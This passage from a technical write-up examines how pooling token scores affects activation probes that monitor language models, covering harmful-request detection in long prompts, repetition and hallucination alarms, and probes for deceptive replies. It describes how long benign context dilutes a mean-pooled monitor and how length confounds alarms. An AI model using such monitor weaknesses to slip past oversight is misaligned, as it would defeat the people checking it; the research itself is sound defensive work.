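The error rates depend on where the team set the threshold. For the main results, they chose it by counting a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as ten times as bad as a miss. When they raised that weight to fifty, rolling attention's miss rate on long prompts rose from 3.0% to 10.0%, and its false alarm rate fell from 1.2% to 0.4%. The published miss rates of the probes trained on short prompts are consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks. If the set was that size, the EMA missed four attacks (1.7%) and rolling attention missed seven (3.0%), too few to rank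 the two by miss rate. The difference in their false alarm rates is much more reliable because it comes from 812 ordinary prompts.

A probe can raise far more false alarms on long prompts than on short ones even when it combines token scores the same way in training and testing. One probe, trained and tested using the maximum over tokens for each of 20 attention heads, raised false alarms on 1.1% of short ordinary prompts and 82% of long ones.

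### Separating the pooling rule from drift

Drift in the activations could also have caused these errors, because tokens hundreds of thousands of positions into a prompt are far beyond any in the training set. Comparing the two linear probes tests this for the misses. Both fit w through the mean and differ only in how they pool the scores afterwards. Switching from the mean to an EMA cut misses from 99.1% to 1.7%, so the direction still responded to harmful requests in long prompts. Dilution therefore explains nearly all the misses of the mean.

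Causal attention is a second reason to think dilution causes the misses. Later tokens can't change the scores of earlier ones, so a harmful request at the start of a prompt gets the same scores it would get alone. If averaging misses a request there that it would catch alone, the scores of the later tokens must have lowered the mean. Breaking the misses down by the request's position would show whether drift also contributes when the request comes later.

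The false alarms are harder to explain. The EMA's false-alarm rate was 1.0% on short ordinary prompts and 13.6% on long ones. Even if the short prompts averaged 10,000 tokens, the long ones were 90 times as long, and 90 independent chances at 1.0% would give a false-alarm rate of 60%. Length alone could therefore account for the whole increase, even if correlation between tokens made the chances far from independent. But the scores of harmless tokens could also have drifted up or down with position, and the long prompts contained much more code.

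One could separate these explanations by cutting each long ordinary prompt into pieces of the training length and running the model on each piece separately, which keeps the text and the number of tokens almost the same. If the highest score across the pieces sets off as many alarms as the uncut prompt, the extra alarms come from having more tokens that could set one off. A clear difference would point to position or to the longer context. If the scores do drift with position, any per-position correction has to come before pooling.

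### When length or timing matters more than the score

Pooled scores can also depend on the length of a reply. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) tested linear probes that detect when a model gets stuck repeating itself. Such replies run until they hit the limit of 4,096 tokens, while healthy ones usually stop much earlier. Taking the maximum of random token scores gave AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.90 in three models, because longer replies have more chances of a high score. Checking only whether a reply had hit the limit gave an AUROC of 0.999.

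The probes scored between 0.992 and 0.999, which says little in that company. What separated them was when they fired. The table shows the probes that read the models' own activations, at thresholds meant to flag at most 5% of healthy replies:

| Model | AUROC of the maximum | First alarm came before the repetition | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 0.999 | 66% | 172 tokens before |
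| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.999 | 59% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral-7B | 0.992 | 26% | 108 tokens after |

Taking the maximum token score discards where that score occurred, so it can't distinguish an early warning from a late detection. Some of the early alarms may also be due to reply length, because the probes flagged more tokens in longer healthy replies.

De Negri and colleagues set each threshold by counting whole replies, which accounts for correlation between token scores. If the limit is an alarm in 5% of healthy replies, it applies equally whether the false flags are scattered or come in runs. If false flags were independent and random, a rate of about 1 in 10,000 tokens would be enough to reach that limit. On new replies to the same kinds of prompts, the probes' false-alarm rates were 4.5–5.6%. On prompts from other sources they were below 1%, but the probes on Llama and Mistral also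 gave fewer early warnings there.

For an alarm that should go off soon after something changes, quality control has long used the cumulative sum (CUSUM):

c_t = max(0, c_(t−1) + s_t − k)

The constant k lies between the typical scores before and after the change. The sum grows while scores stay above k and can't fall below zero, so a long harmless opening doesn't dilute later evidence. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) compared a learned version of CUSUM with a linear probe that judges each token separately, at the same false-alarm rate. The CUSUM detector took 11 to 13 tokens to react to the start of a hallucination, and the probe took 31. These delays cover only the hallucinations each detector caught, so a full comparison also needs the share each one missed.

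### One change of format, two opposite effects

Pooling also determines which superficial features of a text influence its score. An informal experiment from September 2026 trained probes on 287 honest and deceptive role-playing replies and tested them on 912 multiple-choice answers, some of them deliberately wrong. One probe used the average activation over the whole reply, and another used the average over the last four tokens. The experiment then replaced every test reply with a single fixed sentence stating the same answer. The results for Llama-3.2-3B were:

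| Pooling | AUROC, original replies | AUROC, fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reply | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The 95% interval for the difference between the two changes was 0.35 to 0.45, so chance variation in the test examples is unlikely to explain it. Testing only one pooling rule would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

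The reason the effects differ is much less clear. Each pooling rule had its own fitted probe, so the weights changed along with the pooling. The fixed sentence removed the reasoning that had led to a reply being labeled "deceptive", and it always put the answer near the end. The experiment confirmed the pattern in only one model, and in an exploratory test on Gemma-2-9B the new format barely changed the whole-reply AUROC. A score based only on which dataset a question came from reached 0.946, so the probes could have picked up clues about the source. Both probes also ranked the rewritten replies worse than chance, so the new format did not fix either of them.

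### What to report with a pooled score

A pooled AUROC is hard to interpret unless the paper states which tokens were pooled and whether these included prompt and template tokens. The paper also needs to give the exact pooling rule, with its window length or α, and specify whether the rule was applied to raw scores or to probabilities. If training used a different rule, the paper should include that too.

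Readers also need the range of text lengths in the training data, the data used to set the threshold and the test data, separately for positives and negatives. They need the AUROC from using length alone as the score, too. If the probe is used as an alarm, the useful figure is the share of harmless texts that trigger it at each length, up to the longest text the system accepts, counting each text once regardless of how many tokens it contains.

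An adequate statement could be short, as in this example for an invented probe: "The score is the highest average of w·h + b over any 10 consecutive tokens in the reply, excluding template tokens. We trained the probe on this score, using replies of 50 to 2,000 tokens. The threshold flagged 1% of 3,000 harmless replies in that range and 6% of 500 harmless replies of 20,000 tokens. It also flagged 70% of harmful replies in the shorter range and 64% at 20,000 tokens. The median first alarm came 12 tokens after the harmful passage began. Reply length alone distinguished harmful from harmless replies with an AUROC of 0.54."
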